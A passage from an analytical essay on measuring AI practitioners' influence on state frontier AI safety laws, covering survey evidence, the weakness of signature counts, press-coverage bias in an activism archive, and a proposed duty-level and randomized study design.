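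Pew also found that about 60 per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. Company staff may therefore be less worried than letters signed mainly by professors suggest. Both surveys were done before the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed many researchers' minds.

The number of signatures on a letter is a poor measure of how many employees agree with it. If 350 of a laboratory's 1,000 employees want slower progress and one in ten of them signs a letter calling for it, the letter gets 35 signatures. It would also get 35 if only 70 employees agreed and half of them signed. The small share of OpenAI's staff who signed the July letter could therefore mean that few agreed with it or that many agreed but did not sign. An anonymous survey of staff at each frontier developer,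 with questions about specific legal duties, would measure support better than another letter.

### Why the evidence is weak, and a better study

The three state frontier AI laws are too few, and too closely related, to support a statistical estimate of what practitioners contributed. Adding protests over military contracts or pay would enlarge the sample, but most of the demands in it would then be for something other than safety laws.

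Press coverage can also distort the record. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan acknowledge that the archive depends on press reports and that they searched only in English. Seven American companies account for 58 per cent of the actions it records up to 2020. Suppose 20 of 100 campaigns succeed, and the press covers 90 per cent of the successes but only 30 per cent of the failures. The archive will contain 18 successes and 24 failures, so a success rate of 20 per cent will look like 43 per cent. The archive could instead understate the success rate, because private persuasion inside a company leaves no press report.

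It is harder to separate a campaign's effect from that of a shock that arrives at the same time, such as the Floyd protests or the attack on Hugging Face. Boag and colleagues add that the archive records single actions rather than whole campaigns, so it cannot show how a petition contributed to a result years later, or whether a company later reversed that result. Researchers studying nurse staffing could compare states with and without a law, but no similar comparison is available for a letter addressed to the whole US government.

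A better study would track each specific duty in a bill, such as a yearly audit or a deadline for reporting incidents, instead of whole campaigns. Researchers would list every AI safety bill in the 50 states on the day a legislator introduced it. Before they knew the outcome, they would use testimony, letters and lobbying registers to record who supported and opposed each duty. They would then follow the bills, including those that failed, for at least four years and check whether the surviving duties were enforceable.

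The most informative duties would be those that developers opposed. If practitioners campaigned for 20 of 40 such duties, and eight of those 20 became law compared with four of the other 20, the difference would be 20 percentage points. An attack or an election affects the whole bill, so comparing duties within the same bill removes much of its influence, though an attack may still help a reporting duty more than an audit duty. Practitioners might also choose duties that were already likely to pass, which would exaggerate their influence, or fight hardest for those most at risk of being dropped, which would hide it.

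Random assignment would solve that problem. Laboratory engineers could offer briefings on a pending bill to a randomly chosen group of legislators, and researchers could compare how many in each group sponsored, amended or voted for it. If 20 per cent of legislators would co-sponsor a bill without a briefing and 25 per cent with one, the study would need about 1,100 legislators in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, so the study is possible if enough states consider similar bills at once. Because legislators talk to one another, it would be safer to randomly assign whole chambers, but this would require far more legislators, and there might not be enough states.
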